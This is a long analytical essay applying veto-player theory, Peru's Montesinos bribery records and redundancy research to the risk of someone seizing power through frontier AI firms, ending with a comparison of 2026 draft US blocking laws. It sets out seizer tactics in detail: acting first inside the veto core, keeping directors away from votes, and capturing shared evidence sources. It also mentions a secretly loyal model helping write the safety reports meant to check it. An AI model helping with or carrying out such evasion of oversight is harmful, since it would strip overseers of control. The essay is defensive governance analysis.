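Some veto holders would protect a seizure without favouring it. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that an opposition party may refuse a deal that improves policy if it expects the government to get the credit. Ganghof measures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will accept in a new policy, divided by the distance from its ideal point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is 1, so a player accepts any improvement.

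Officials who fear blame for a major AI decision might need a larger improvement before they accept a change. With a ratio of 0.6, officials below 6.75 refuse the move from 3 to 9, and those above 5.25 refuse the move back. An official at 6 would therefore block the seizure beforehand and its full reversal afterwards, even without being bribed or changing their views.

### Acting first when nobody can agree

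The same problem arises in ordinary government when an agency changes a policy before anyone votes. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, show that the House, the Senate and the president may then be unable to restore their original bargain, even if they notice the change at once and still hold the same positions. If the new policy lies among their three ideal points, at least one of them prefers it to the old bargain and will veto a return. If it lies outside, all three want to change it, but they bargain from a different starting point and will probably reach a different deal.

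*Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell 1999) makes a similar argument about presidents. A president can issue an order quickly and without notice, and wins by default if Congress and the courts don't respond effectively. Suppose current policy is at 3 on a scale, the middle member of Congress is at 4, and the member whose vote decides whether a veto survives is at 6. A president at 9 can then move policy to 6 by order. Most members would prefer 4, but the president would veto their bill, and a third of Congress would uphold the veto. Presidents have used orders both to intern Japanese Americans and to desegregate the armed forces, so the power to act first does not always serve the same political ends.

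Tsebelis concludes that, in general, bureaucrats and judges have more freedom when there are many veto players with distant views, because the veto players cannot agree to overrule them. According to Yataganas and Tsebelis, someone who acts first can choose any point in the core without being overruled. If their ideal point lies outside the core, their best choice is the nearest point inside it.

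An executive at an AI firm could use the same strategy. If the core runs from 2 to 4, an executive who wants 9 can safely go only as far as 4. If undoing the act also needs the consent of a government at 8, the core runs from 2 to 8 and the executive can go as far as 8. Stopping there is better for the executive than taking 9 at once, because at 9 the others would all agree to go back at least a little. With an extra veto over corrections, a seizer can therefore gain by stopping just short of the point where everyone else would agree to a reversal.

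### Evidence from courts and agencies

The best evidence for Tsebelis's claim is about judges. Until the mid-1980s, European Community laws generally needed the consent of every member government, and the European Court of Justice made its most important decisions in those years. Majority voting began in 1987 and made it easier for governments to legislate. Tsebelis cites Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett, who found that the court then became less active. Other things also changed in Europe during this period, but the comparison is at least of the same court under both voting rules.

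In Italy, the governing parties and the Communists together had enough votes to amend the constitution and so override the Constitutional Court. Yataganas and Tsebelis report that Santoni and Zucchini studied the years 1956 to 1992 and found that the court grew bolder when the government and the Communists were further apart.

Tsebelis acknowledges that there is less evidence about agencies. In one example, Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing parties controlled the two houses of parliament.

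The political scientist Terry Moe, writing partly with Michael Caldwell, expected the opposite for agencies. Politicians who share power and distrust one another write detailed laws that leave officials little freedom, while a British government with a single-party majority has less need to, because it can tell its officials what to do. Tsebelis answers that rivals can write a detailed law only if they agree on the details, and that otherwise the law stays vague and the agency keeps its freedom. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both detailed and vague laws fit it.

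American air pollution policy gives some support to both sides. McCubbins and colleagues argue that after courts read the Clean Air Act of 1970 as protecting places where the air was already clean, Congress and the president could not restore the policy they had originally agreed on. But in 1977 they agreed on stricter procedures, which made another unexpected shift in policy less likely by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to keep fuller records and explain its decisions more clearly.

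Ganghof doubts that many tests of the theory could have refuted it, because researchers have only crude measures of what parties want and could have blamed those measures if a test had failed. Tsebelis's own study of European labour laws found fewer important laws where governing parties were further apart, but the result loses its statistical significance without four unusual governments. Ganghof also shows that judges can surprise the parties that chose them. German parties and judges accept the principle of taxing incomes equally, but judges apply it more strictly because they don't have to balance a budget or win an election. A regulator who shares a firm's general aims could likewise disagree with it over a particular model.

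In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) compare countries and find no sign that more veto players make a government worse at adapting its policies. They argue that people who expect to deal with one another for years have reasons to cooperate, and that more veto players can strengthen those reasons. Expecting to work together again might help honest boards and agencies agree on a quick response to a seizure. A seizer has little reason to cooperate, because someone who expects permanent control may never need the others again.

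First movers also face pressure from the public. Legislation to reverse a president's order usually fails because the president can veto it, but *Congressional Pushback in the Public Sphere* (2020) reports survey experiments in which criticism from Congress reduced support for such orders. Moe and Howell agree that presidents choose carefully when to act because going too far would hurt them, and *The Dual Executive* adds that presidents sometimes use orders to work with Congress instead of around it. But these restraints depend on a president's need for voters and allies, which would be smaller for someone whose AI can do the work of soldiers and staff.

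None of this evidence comes from AI firms. The most plausible, though limited, lesson for them is that when several people must consent to overrule an act, whoever acts first has more freedom, especially if those people disagree and no one has restricted the act beforehand.

### Many consents to concentrate control, few to halt or undo it

A law can avoid protecting a seizure by requiring many consents for acts that concentrate control, such as giving one person sole access to a model, and few for acts that halt such a move or restore the earlier arrangement. In the example, the government could keep its veto over the move from 3 to 9 but have none over the move back. Even if the government's position later moved to 8, the trust, the staff and the board could return to 3 without its consent.

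Constitutions often require more consents for some acts than for others, though usually for a different purpose. As *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) notes, an ordinary US law needs a simple majority in each house of Congress, while a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of each house and three-quarters of the state legislatures. China's National People's Congress can pass an ordinary law by simple majority but needs two-thirds to change the constitution. These rules make it as hard to add a protection as to remove one. For AI, the number of consents required should depend on whether an act concentrates control or spreads it.

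Tsebelis warns against trying to get both stability and easy change from the same institution. Different decisions can instead have different veto players. In the United States, for example, an independent agency sets monetary policy, while ordinary laws need the House, the Senate and the president. A frontier firm could similarly let one body suspend a person's access to a model but require several to grant it.

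A firm can also require different majorities for different decisions by the same body. Yataganas and Tsebelis calculate that under the voting rules of the 2001 Treaty of Nice, 3.6% of the possible groupings of 25 member governments could pass a law, while a later proposal would have raised this to 22.5%. On a board of seven, half of all possible groupings have at least the four votes needed for a simple majority, but 6% have at least six. The board could require six votes to give someone sole access and two to suspend it. These counts ignore which members tend to vote together, so they don't measure the actual chance of agreement.

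The difficult part is telling a seizure from an attempt to stop one. Someone who seizes a firm will call it a rescue, and a board that dismisses a dangerous chief executive will be accused of staging a coup. One test is whether the act gives anyone more control than they had under the last lawful arrangement. Pausing a model doesn't, and neither does restoring access to the people who lawfully had it before. Installing a new chief executive does give someone more control, so it should need more consents than suspending the old one.

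Acts that concentrate control should also need advance notice. McCubbins and colleagues think slow administrative procedures provide it. Under the most formal US procedure, an agency must announce a proposed rule, take comments, hold a hearing and publish its evidence before the rule takes effect. This slows everyone down, but it lets opponents act while the old policy is still in force. A notice requirement wouldn't prevent someone from copying a model in secret, but it would make an unannounced transfer a clear breach, which any single body could halt without first arguing about the transfer's merits.

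### An easy halt can be a weapon

One objection to making an AI easy to stop is that whoever can stop it can also use the threat to get other things. If any one of four bodies can order a halt, a person who wants to misuse that power needs to capture only one of them.

Even a power only to delay can give its holder a lot of influence. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills but can't veto them. Tsebelis cites cases in which it delayed bills until an election, after which the government dropped them. A lower house that needs a law soon will often make concessions to avoid such a delay. Frontier firms have a similar reason to make concessions when a rival is about to release a better model. In June 2026, a directive that took effect within hours gave US officials weeks to bargain with Anthropic.

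This is a good reason to limit halts, but not to make them as hard to order as transfers of control, because a halt can be set to expire, while a successful seizure may never end. A short halt should need one consent, and a longer one should need more. Suppose a halt costs a firm $50 million a week. An official who can keep a model off the market indefinitely can demand almost anything. If the halt expires after two weeks unless two other bodies renew it, and the official can't order a new one the next day, the official can still harm the firm, but refusing the demands costs it at most $100 million.

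Some halts concentrate control and should need consent from many parties. If an official halts the models of every firm but one, the leaders of that firm gain power over everyone who needs AI. A general halt that exempts the official's allies concentrates control in the same way. A halt could also switch off systems that hospitals use or that protect computer networks from attack, so the power to order one should cover only the system under suspicion, not everything the firm runs. With these limits, the rule allows more false alarms in exchange for a better chance of stopping a real seizure.

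### When AI moves faster than the veto holders

The examples so far have assumed that the status quo doesn't change while people decide what to do. But if a seizer has a working AI, the system could make more copies of itself, change the firm's security or help train an obedient successor each day, so even honest veto holders who all agree may act too late.

Suppose that a shutdown has a 90% chance of working on the day the seizure is discovered, and that the chance falls by a third every week. If the shutdown needs one consent, which takes a week, it works 60% of the time. If it needs four consents, one after another, it works 18% of the time. If each body also has a 20% chance of being captured, and a captured body refuses, the chances are 48% with one consent and 7% with four. These figures are illustrative, but delay and capture make each other worse because every extra consent adds both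 more waiting and another body that could be captured.

Voting rules that count absent members can add to the delay. The European Parliament must pass some amendments by a majority of all its members. If a quarter are absent, Tsebelis notes, such an amendment needs two-thirds of those present, and if half are absent, it needs all of them. Parliament's leaders therefore grouped votes on Wednesdays, when more members came. A board of seven that always needs four votes would have to be unanimous if three directors were travelling, ill or too frightened to come. Someone trying to seize power could therefore make a halt harder by keeping directors away, without having to win them over. An emergency halt should need only a majority of those present, or the decision of one person whom the board authorised in advance.

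People can act quickly when they need few consents. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors got their chief executive back in less than five days. A fast AI might still do too much in that time, so some halts should take effect before anyone meets. A firm could set its systems to suspend a training run automatically if someone gets access that the required bodies have not approved, and let the run resume only when several of them agree. If the veto holders were slow or divided, the run would then stay suspended rather than continue.

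## Test whether the veto holders can be captured together

When a single appointment, bribe or threat can capture several veto holders together, multiplying their separate chances of capture overstates the protection they give.

Suppose someone trying to seize power must capture three veto holders and has a 20% chance of capturing each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of capturing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Adding a fourth holder with the same 20% chance lowers it to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

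Now suppose that part of each holder's 20% comes from one cause that takes all of them at once, such as a patron who can replace every one. Give this shared cause a 5% chance. When it doesn't strike, each holder can still fall for separate reasons, with a chance *r*. To keep each holder's total chance at 20%,

0.05 + 0.95 × *r* = 0.2, so *r* = 0.15 / 0.95 ≈ 0.158.

All three holders fall if the shared cause strikes, or if it doesn't and each falls separately:

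0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%.

With a fourth holder, the last term becomes 0.158⁴ and the total is 5.1%. Each holder is as hard to capture as before, but the risk with three holders is nearly seven times as high, and adding the fourth reduces that risk by about 6% instead of 80%. Adding more holders cannot bring the risk below 5%.

Other changes to the same three holders do much more:

| Change | Chance that all the holders fall |
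|---|---|
| None | 5.4% |
| Add a fourth holder like the others | 5.1% |
| Add a fourth that only the shared cause can capture | 5.0% |
| Halve the shared cause to 2.5%, with each holder's total still at 20% | 3.1% |
| Add a fourth that the shared cause can't reach, but that falls half the time | 2.7% |
| Add a fourth that the shared cause can't reach, and that falls 20% of the time | 1.1% |

An agency that gives way half the time is therefore worth more than an almost incorruptible one that the same patron can replace.

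When veto holders share a cause of capture, the capture of one is also evidence that others have been captured. If the holders are independent, learning that one has been captured leaves the probability for any other at 20%. With the shared cause, that probability rises to 37%, and if three have been captured, the probability that the fourth has been too is 94%.

The effect reverses when a seizer needs to capture only one body, for example to stop others from undoing a seizure. The chance that at least one of four holders is captured drops from 59% to 52%, because some of the captures now happen together. This gain in safety is small compared with the loss when the seizer must capture all four.

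### Where a shared cause can come from

Veto holders can most obviously be captured together when they all depend on the same person for their jobs. If Congress gave vetoes to the secretaries of commerce, war and the treasury, the law would name three veto players, but the president could dismiss all three. A founder with most of the shareholder votes can likewise remove a company's directors.

Governments can use contracts and licences to put pressure on veto holders even when no single patron appoints them all. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business in February 2026, the firm's founders, investors and employees with shares all stood to lose money. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, so a threat to the firm's value affects them less directly. If an agency could both buy a firm's models and forbid their release, one official could threaten the firm's income in two ways.

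Investors can connect formally separate bodies. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power and work for the US military. Either could use its position as a supplier to press the firm's managers while also raising concerns about the firm with officials. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised such concerns with officials in June.

The easiest way to capture several veto holders together may be through a source of information they share, because this requires no bribe. A board, a trust and an agency may all rely on one test report. METR has evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could wrongly reassure both firms' boards at the same time. In the worst case, a model secretly loyal to someone trying to seize power helps write the safety report for the board and also helps the agency check it. Both bodies would then decide honestly, but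 on evidence that person controls.

People also move between these bodies. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In 2024 he left the trust to lead safety work at the government's new AI testing office. Nothing suggests he acted improperly, and a testing office needs people who understand the models. But people who have worked together may share friends and blind spots, and an official who hopes for a job at a firm has a reason to please it.

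### When one party holds both branches

Madison expected the members of each branch to defend it because their own ambitions depended on its power. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that political parties had broken this link. A legislator's career depends more on the party's success than on the power of Congress, so legislators gain much more from exposing a president of the other party than one of their own. Congress and the president may therefore hardly compete unless different parties control them.

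NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* reports that the article caused controversy months before publication because it challenged an idea that American schoolchildren learn by heart. Tsebelis would call a Congress that wants what the president wants "absorbed", meaning that its veto adds no constraint beyond the president's own.

Some history fits the argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that Congress investigated Watergate, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair while Democrats controlled it and Republicans held the White House. The House has impeached presidents four times, in 1868, 1998, 2019 and 2021, and each time the president's opponents controlled it. But a Congress controlled by the president's own party sometimes provides oversight too. Under Democratic presidents, a Democratic Senate set up the Truman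 Committee in 1941, which exposed waste in military contracts, and Democratic senators held critical televised hearings on the Vietnam War in 1966.

The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) replies that members of Congress ought to protect their institution whoever is president, and that the separation of powers has broken down when they do so only against the other party. This is a reasonable standard for legislators, but the reply largely concedes that party loyalty affects whether they defend Congress, and someone designing a veto has to plan for how legislators will actually behave.

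The legal scholar Gregory Elinson disputes the description because parties are often divided. Splits within the majority often keep Congress from approving the president's agenda, even when one party controls both branches. They also make divided government a weaker check than it looks, since a fragmented majority struggles to limit a president. So common party control only partly ties the branches together, and how much depends on how united the party is. A draft by Stephen Gardbaum, announced on Election Law Blog, extends the original argument to every form of government and adds that the voting method shapes the parties themselves.

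An election can therefore merge two veto players over AI without any change in the law. Suppose, for illustration, that a president wants to block a rival's model and needs both an agency head and a committee of Congress to agree. The agency head, whom the president appointed, agrees 90% of the time. The committee agrees 20% of the time if the other party runs it and 70% if the president's party does. The chance that both agree rises from 18% to 63% when the president's party takes over the committee. A veto that may last for decades should be judged by how it would work in the worst political years.

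Firms have factions rather than political parties. Directors, staff and investors who believe that everything depends on one chief executive may act together in a crisis, as most of OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

### What Montesinos paid

In the 1990s Peru had opposition parties, courts, regular elections, a presidential term limit and a free press. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, used bribes to gain control of most of these checks. He made the people he bribed sign contracts and receipts, and he filmed many of the meetings. The records helped him keep track of more than 1,600 people and put anyone who turned on him at risk of exposure too.

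*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to list the prices paid in bribes. Its sources are transcripts of 66 meetings, bribe receipts, congressional reports, insiders' testimony and interviews with officials, journalists and prosecutors. The data cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori a third term.

| Who took the bribes | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
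|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Owners of television channels | $500,000 at two channels and $1.5 million at the largest | More than $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of those involved. Even a large error in that total would not close the gap. One television channel cost five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined.

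Legislators were cheap to bribe because Montesinos needed only some of them. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides, two more than he needed, so that none of them could demand more by threatening to withdraw a decisive vote. He paid five others to stay in their parties as informants. In all, he paid 17 of the 69 opposition members, and if one asked too much he could try another. He also needed only three of the five judges on the Supreme Court.

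Television was different because any channel Montesinos failed to buy could still broadcast the story, so each owner could demand a large share of what the whole scheme was worth. Economists call this holdup power. Suppose each legislator or owner has a 20% chance of being for sale, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least ten sellers among 69 legislators is then about 91%, while the chance that all six television companies will sell is 0.006%.

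Yet six owners took money or favours in return for giving Montesinos what he wanted. Either each owner's chance of being captured was much higher than 20%, or their captures had a common cause. Debt is a likely one, because the channels owed a lot of money and Montesinos could exploit that. He got a bank to refinance about $13 million that two of them owed. The state also became the country's largest advertiser and let media companies work off unpaid taxes by carrying its advertisements.

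Television owners' wealth also explains part of the price, since a few thousand dollars would hardly tempt them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that it explains the whole price, because debt had made the owners readier to sell. They think television also cost more because more was at stake. Citizens can bring down a government that breaks the rules, but few will act unless they expect others to. People learn from a broadcast both what happened and that everyone else knows about it.

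### Checks that fall in sequence

The Peruvian checks were also dependent because capturing one made it easier to capture the next. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, broadcast reports that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press, as well as reports on Montesinos's income. By his own later account, Ivcher turned down $19 million for control of the news. The Interior Ministry then revoked his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders beholden to Montesinos. Captured judges on the elections board let Fujimori run for a third term, and captured television stations kept honest judges from being heard.

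A sequence like this can be as dangerous as a shared cause. If a seizer has a 20% chance of capturing the first body, and each capture doubles the chance of capturing the next, the chance of capturing all three is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 6.4%, compared with 0.8% if the bodies were independent. At a firm, someone who captured the board could appoint a new head of security, who could then restrict what the trust's advisers see.

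McMillan and Zoido argue that controlling the media was valuable to Montesinos on its own, and more valuable if he also controlled the judges. They argue that controlling the judges was worth nothing to him if the media could still expose the scheme.

Montesinos had not bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. Its owner, an old and financially sound newspaper, valued its reputation. In September 2000 two opposition legislators obtained a tape that Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken from his office, which showed Montesinos paying a legislator $15,000 to change parties. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets. The other channels followed, although Montesinos warned their owners that they would fall with him. The tapes had helped hold his network together, but they also helped bring it down all at once. The government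 collapsed, and some 1,600 people later faced criminal charges.

Exposure doesn't always bring down a leader. In Ukraine, secret recordings released in 2000 caught President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents, but he stayed in power despite large protests. When Montesinos was exposed, Peru's economy was already weak and a blatantly rigged election had brought people into the streets. The size of his bribes reflects what he thought he had to pay, and he misjudged Channel N, the station that brought him down.

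The strongest lesson for an AI firm is that an evaluator who can expose a scheme by publishing a finding without anyone's permission has some of a television owner's holdup power, even without a veto. Several such evaluators would be hard to silence one by one. But if the firm can end all their access with a single decision, they can all fail for the same reason, much as Peru's channels did.

### More people to bribe, or cheaper people?

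Peru's case alone can't show whether adding veto players generally helps. Andrews and Montinola (2004) tested this on 35 emerging democracies. In their model, officials can take bribes or vote for laws that strengthen the rule of law, and colluding to take bribes gets harder as more officials have to agree. They counted veto players using Tsebelis's principles and found that countries with several tended to have a stronger rule of law.

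The result supports adding veto players, but the causation could run the other way, because several independent parties may be easier to sustain in a country where courts and contracts already work. The result also favours veto players with separate interests over a long list of offices, because Tsebelis's principles don't count players who merely duplicate others.

Acemoglu and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that checks make politicians cheaper to bribe because checks reduce what politicians can take from office. In their model, checks are also less likely to emerge where the elite is well organised and therefore better at buying influence. If they are right, the countries that most need protection from bribery are among the least likely to have checks.

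The cost of bribery depends on how many politicians a briber must win over, which Andrews and Montinola examine, and on the price of each, which Acemoglu and colleagues examine. Suppose a politician values money at its square root. An unchecked politician who already takes 100 from office values that at 10, and would need another 44 to raise the value to 12. A checked politician who takes nothing would need only 4 to gain the same 2 points of satisfaction. In this illustration, bribing eleven checked politicians costs as much as bribing one unchecked politician. If a single payment to a party leader can win over all eleven, the briber may pay even less.

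Either the firm or the government could try to bribe a veto holder. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model a rich elite bribes the president, while in Peru the president's own man, Montesinos, bribed the people who were meant to check the president. A frontier firm with billions of dollars resembles the elite, and a regulator on a government salary resembles a politician who is cheap to bribe. A government that wants control of a firm's models is closer to Montesinos, and can offer contracts and favourable rulings instead of cash. A veto holder needs protection against both, such as secure tenure, good pay and a long ban on taking jobs or money from the firm.

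### Why more guards can mean less security

Extra protection can fail even when nobody pays a bribe. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the plants less safe. The argument draws on engineers' experience with redundancy, the use of backup parts that can take over when others fail.

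Engineers calculate the benefit of a backup by multiplying the chances of failure. If each of two parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.00000001, provided that the failures are independent (Downer 2009, *When Failure is an Option*). In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet stopped over the Indian Ocean because the plane had flown through volcanic ash. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its backup ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. Two agencies that use the same test for hidden loyalties would have the same problem.

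Sagan calls this a common-mode error and applies the idea to guards, because each new guard is one more insider who might help the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. That figure isn't the risk per guard, but it shows that guards can be a large part of the danger.

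Inspectors at an AI agency could likewise steal a model if they had direct access to it. In the example with three independent holders, adding a fourth cuts the risk from 0.8% to 0.16%. But if the new agency's access creates a separate chance of theft above about 0.64%, the total risk rises. With the 5% shared cause, the fourth holder adds less protection, so the total risk rises once the chance of theft exceeds about 0.33%.

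Sagan's other two mechanisms are shirking and overcompensation. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem. Suppose one careful reviewer misses a flaw 40% of the time. Two such reviewers working independently both miss it 16% of the time. But if each relies on the other and therefore misses it 70% of the time, both miss it 49% of the time, which is worse than having one careful reviewer.

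Overcompensation means taking more risks because a backup exists. A board might approve a more dangerous training run because an agency will inspect the result, and the agency might pass a model it has doubts about because the firm can always switch it off. Norman adds that dedicated workers get around security that slows them down, such as by propping open locked doors. An engineer who waits weeks for permission to use a model may keep a private copy to finish the work, and someone trying to seize power could then steal that copy.

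### How strong are these effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another but objects that Sagan assumed the size of the effects. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each added guard lowers everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaces the subtraction with multiplication, so that each added guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The chance that at least one guard succeeds then looks very different:

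| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Keep 85% each time | Keep 95% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does harm and a sixth makes the force useless, but under the mildest assumption, every guard in the table helps. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, but says theory alone can't determine the shape of the curve.

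A larger guard force can also allow new safeguards, such as requiring two people to be present for any dangerous task. Russian nuclear weapons guards require three. Against three attackers, one traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but probably not in a force of twenty. Expanding a force quickly is riskier. Bunn cites interviews suggesting that after 2001 some American plants overworked their guards, checked recruits less thoroughly and trained them less. A new AI agency that had to hire hundreds of inspectors in a year could make the same mistakes.

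Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Common-mode error made security fall after an initial rise, and shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a fall by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. In the model, the ability to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows, so infiltration becomes more likely with each round of hiring. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but Ghaffarzadegan had little real data on security, so it can't show how often such failures happen. It does suggest that an agency should expand vetting and supervision before adding staff.

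### From states and power plants to firms

The arithmetic of shared causes also applies to AI firms, because it doesn't depend on what the veto holders do, but the effect sizes from other settings don't carry over. Nobody has measured how often a firm's board and its regulator are captured together, and we can't estimate the cost of bribing a trustee in San Francisco from a bribe paid in Lima in 2000.

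A firm's veto holders are easier to capture than a state's in some ways and harder in others. Montesinos could choose among 69 legislators, while someone who wants to capture Anthropic's trust must win over three particular people. Each may demand more, but there are fewer people to approach. A firm can also lawfully keep secrets that a parliament could not, so it may have no equivalent of Channel N. But a firm can write independence into its contracts in a few weeks, for example by guaranteeing an evaluator's access for five years, whereas a country may need to amend its constitution.

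For a particular arrangement, the following questions help to show whether the holders depend on one another:

- Who could remove each holder, or cut its budget, within a year? Holders with the same name beside them should count as roughly one.
- What loss would hurt several of them together? It might be a contract, a licence, a share price or a supply of chips.
- Who wrote the evidence that each one reads, and did the same AI system help with all of it?
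- Where did the members work before, and where do they hope to work next?
- If one holder fell, would the others find out, and would they become easier to capture?
- Has any of them ever refused something that the others approved? Agreement on harmless models reveals little, but a costly refusal is good evidence of independence.
- Who can warn the public without asking the others?

Written answers can mislead, so the veto holders are worth testing too. Bunn recommends learning from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites must undergo, while allowing for guards who know that a test is under way. A firm and an agency could let an outside team plant a flaw in a test model, or send a false request for access, and record which bodies fail to catch it. If two bodies each miss 20% of the tests independently, both should miss about 4 in 100. With the shared cause in the example, both would miss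 about 7. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so a hundred tests would reveal only strong dependence. Such tests would also be a poor measure of loyalty to a patron, because officials who catch every planted flaw may still give in to pressure from the president.

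## Draft a government veto that cannot become a command

A veto may pass from an honest official to a dishonest one, so its wording has to limit what a captured holder could do with it. US lawmakers and firms drafted several such vetoes in 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations and options for lawmakers. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

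| Choice | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's leaked draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a block can stop | Deployment of further models and, in extreme cases, use of those already deployed | Release or use | Development, deployment and internal use |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary |
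| Grounds | Any of four listed violations | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | A present or impending risk on the same scale |
| If nobody acts | The model goes ahead | The model goes ahead | The model goes ahead |
| How long a block lasts | Until the firm corrects the violation | 45 days at first | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
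| Who can overturn it | A court, on a fast schedule | The court itself makes the decision | The secretary, and a court once there is a final order |

### Which acts it covers

Anthropic's framework focuses on deployment. Its remedies are fines for deploying a model without adequate safeguards, a ban on deploying further models until the firm corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. These remedies might not prevent a seizure of power from inside the firm, because insiders could use a model without releasing it.

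Five months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation that go further. The one on blocking, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), would let the government stop internal training and internal use as well as releases if they present "an unacceptable risk to the public". The FRONTIER Act covers the same activities. It also extends a block to any model the firm makes by modifying the blocked one or trains largely on its outputs, so the firm can't avoid the block by renaming the model.

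Power to block training is more useful than power to block release, whether its holder is honest or captured. A firm that can't release a model loses the income from that model, but one that can't train may never catch up with its rivals, so it has more reason to give an official whatever the official wants.

Some limits on training avoid this problem. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one, and Anthropic already makes its own new models wait 14 days. If every firm has to wait equally long and nobody can grant exemptions, officials can't offer a firm a shorter wait in return for something they want.

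### Seizure of power is not on the lists

None of these texts lists seizure of power as a ground for a block. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The leaked draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act covers help with weapons, models that evade control, and cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight. Amodei's November list adds "other key national security risks", which could include a coup, but also almost anything else.

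A seizure could therefore fall outside every listed ground. If a chief executive trains a model to obey nobody else, the model has not escaped in the ordinary sense, because it does what the head of the firm wants. A lawyer could argue that the company is the developer and that the model is evading its control. But the FRONTIER Act would still require a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and a bloodless takeover might not cause harm on that scale.

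Many critics think these thresholds are too high for ordinary disasters too. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) fairly replies that setting a threshold for one drastic power does not make smaller harms acceptable. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had copied the numbers from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Lower numbers would let the government act against smaller attacks and accidents, but they would do little to prevent a seizure of power, because neither deaths nor property damage measures who controls an AI.

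Two parts of Anthropic's framework come closer. It requires security against insiders, and firms must report within 15 days if anyone copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation or maliciously alters them. But the chief executive may be the one who authorises the copying. The reporting duty would cover more cases if the law treated copying as authorised only when the board and one other body had approved it.

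Simply adding "seizure of power" to the grounds could make matters worse. An official could accuse a rival's supporters of plotting a coup and halt the AI they use, and they would struggle to disprove a plot that was supposedly secret. It would be safer to list acts that an inspector can check:

- giving one person or a small group access to a frontier model that nobody else can monitor;
- training a model to hide instructions or loyalties from the people responsible for it;
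- switching off or deleting the records of who used a model and for what;
- moving a model's weights without the consents that the firm's own rules require.

The acts should count whether an insider or an official carries them out.

### Who holds it

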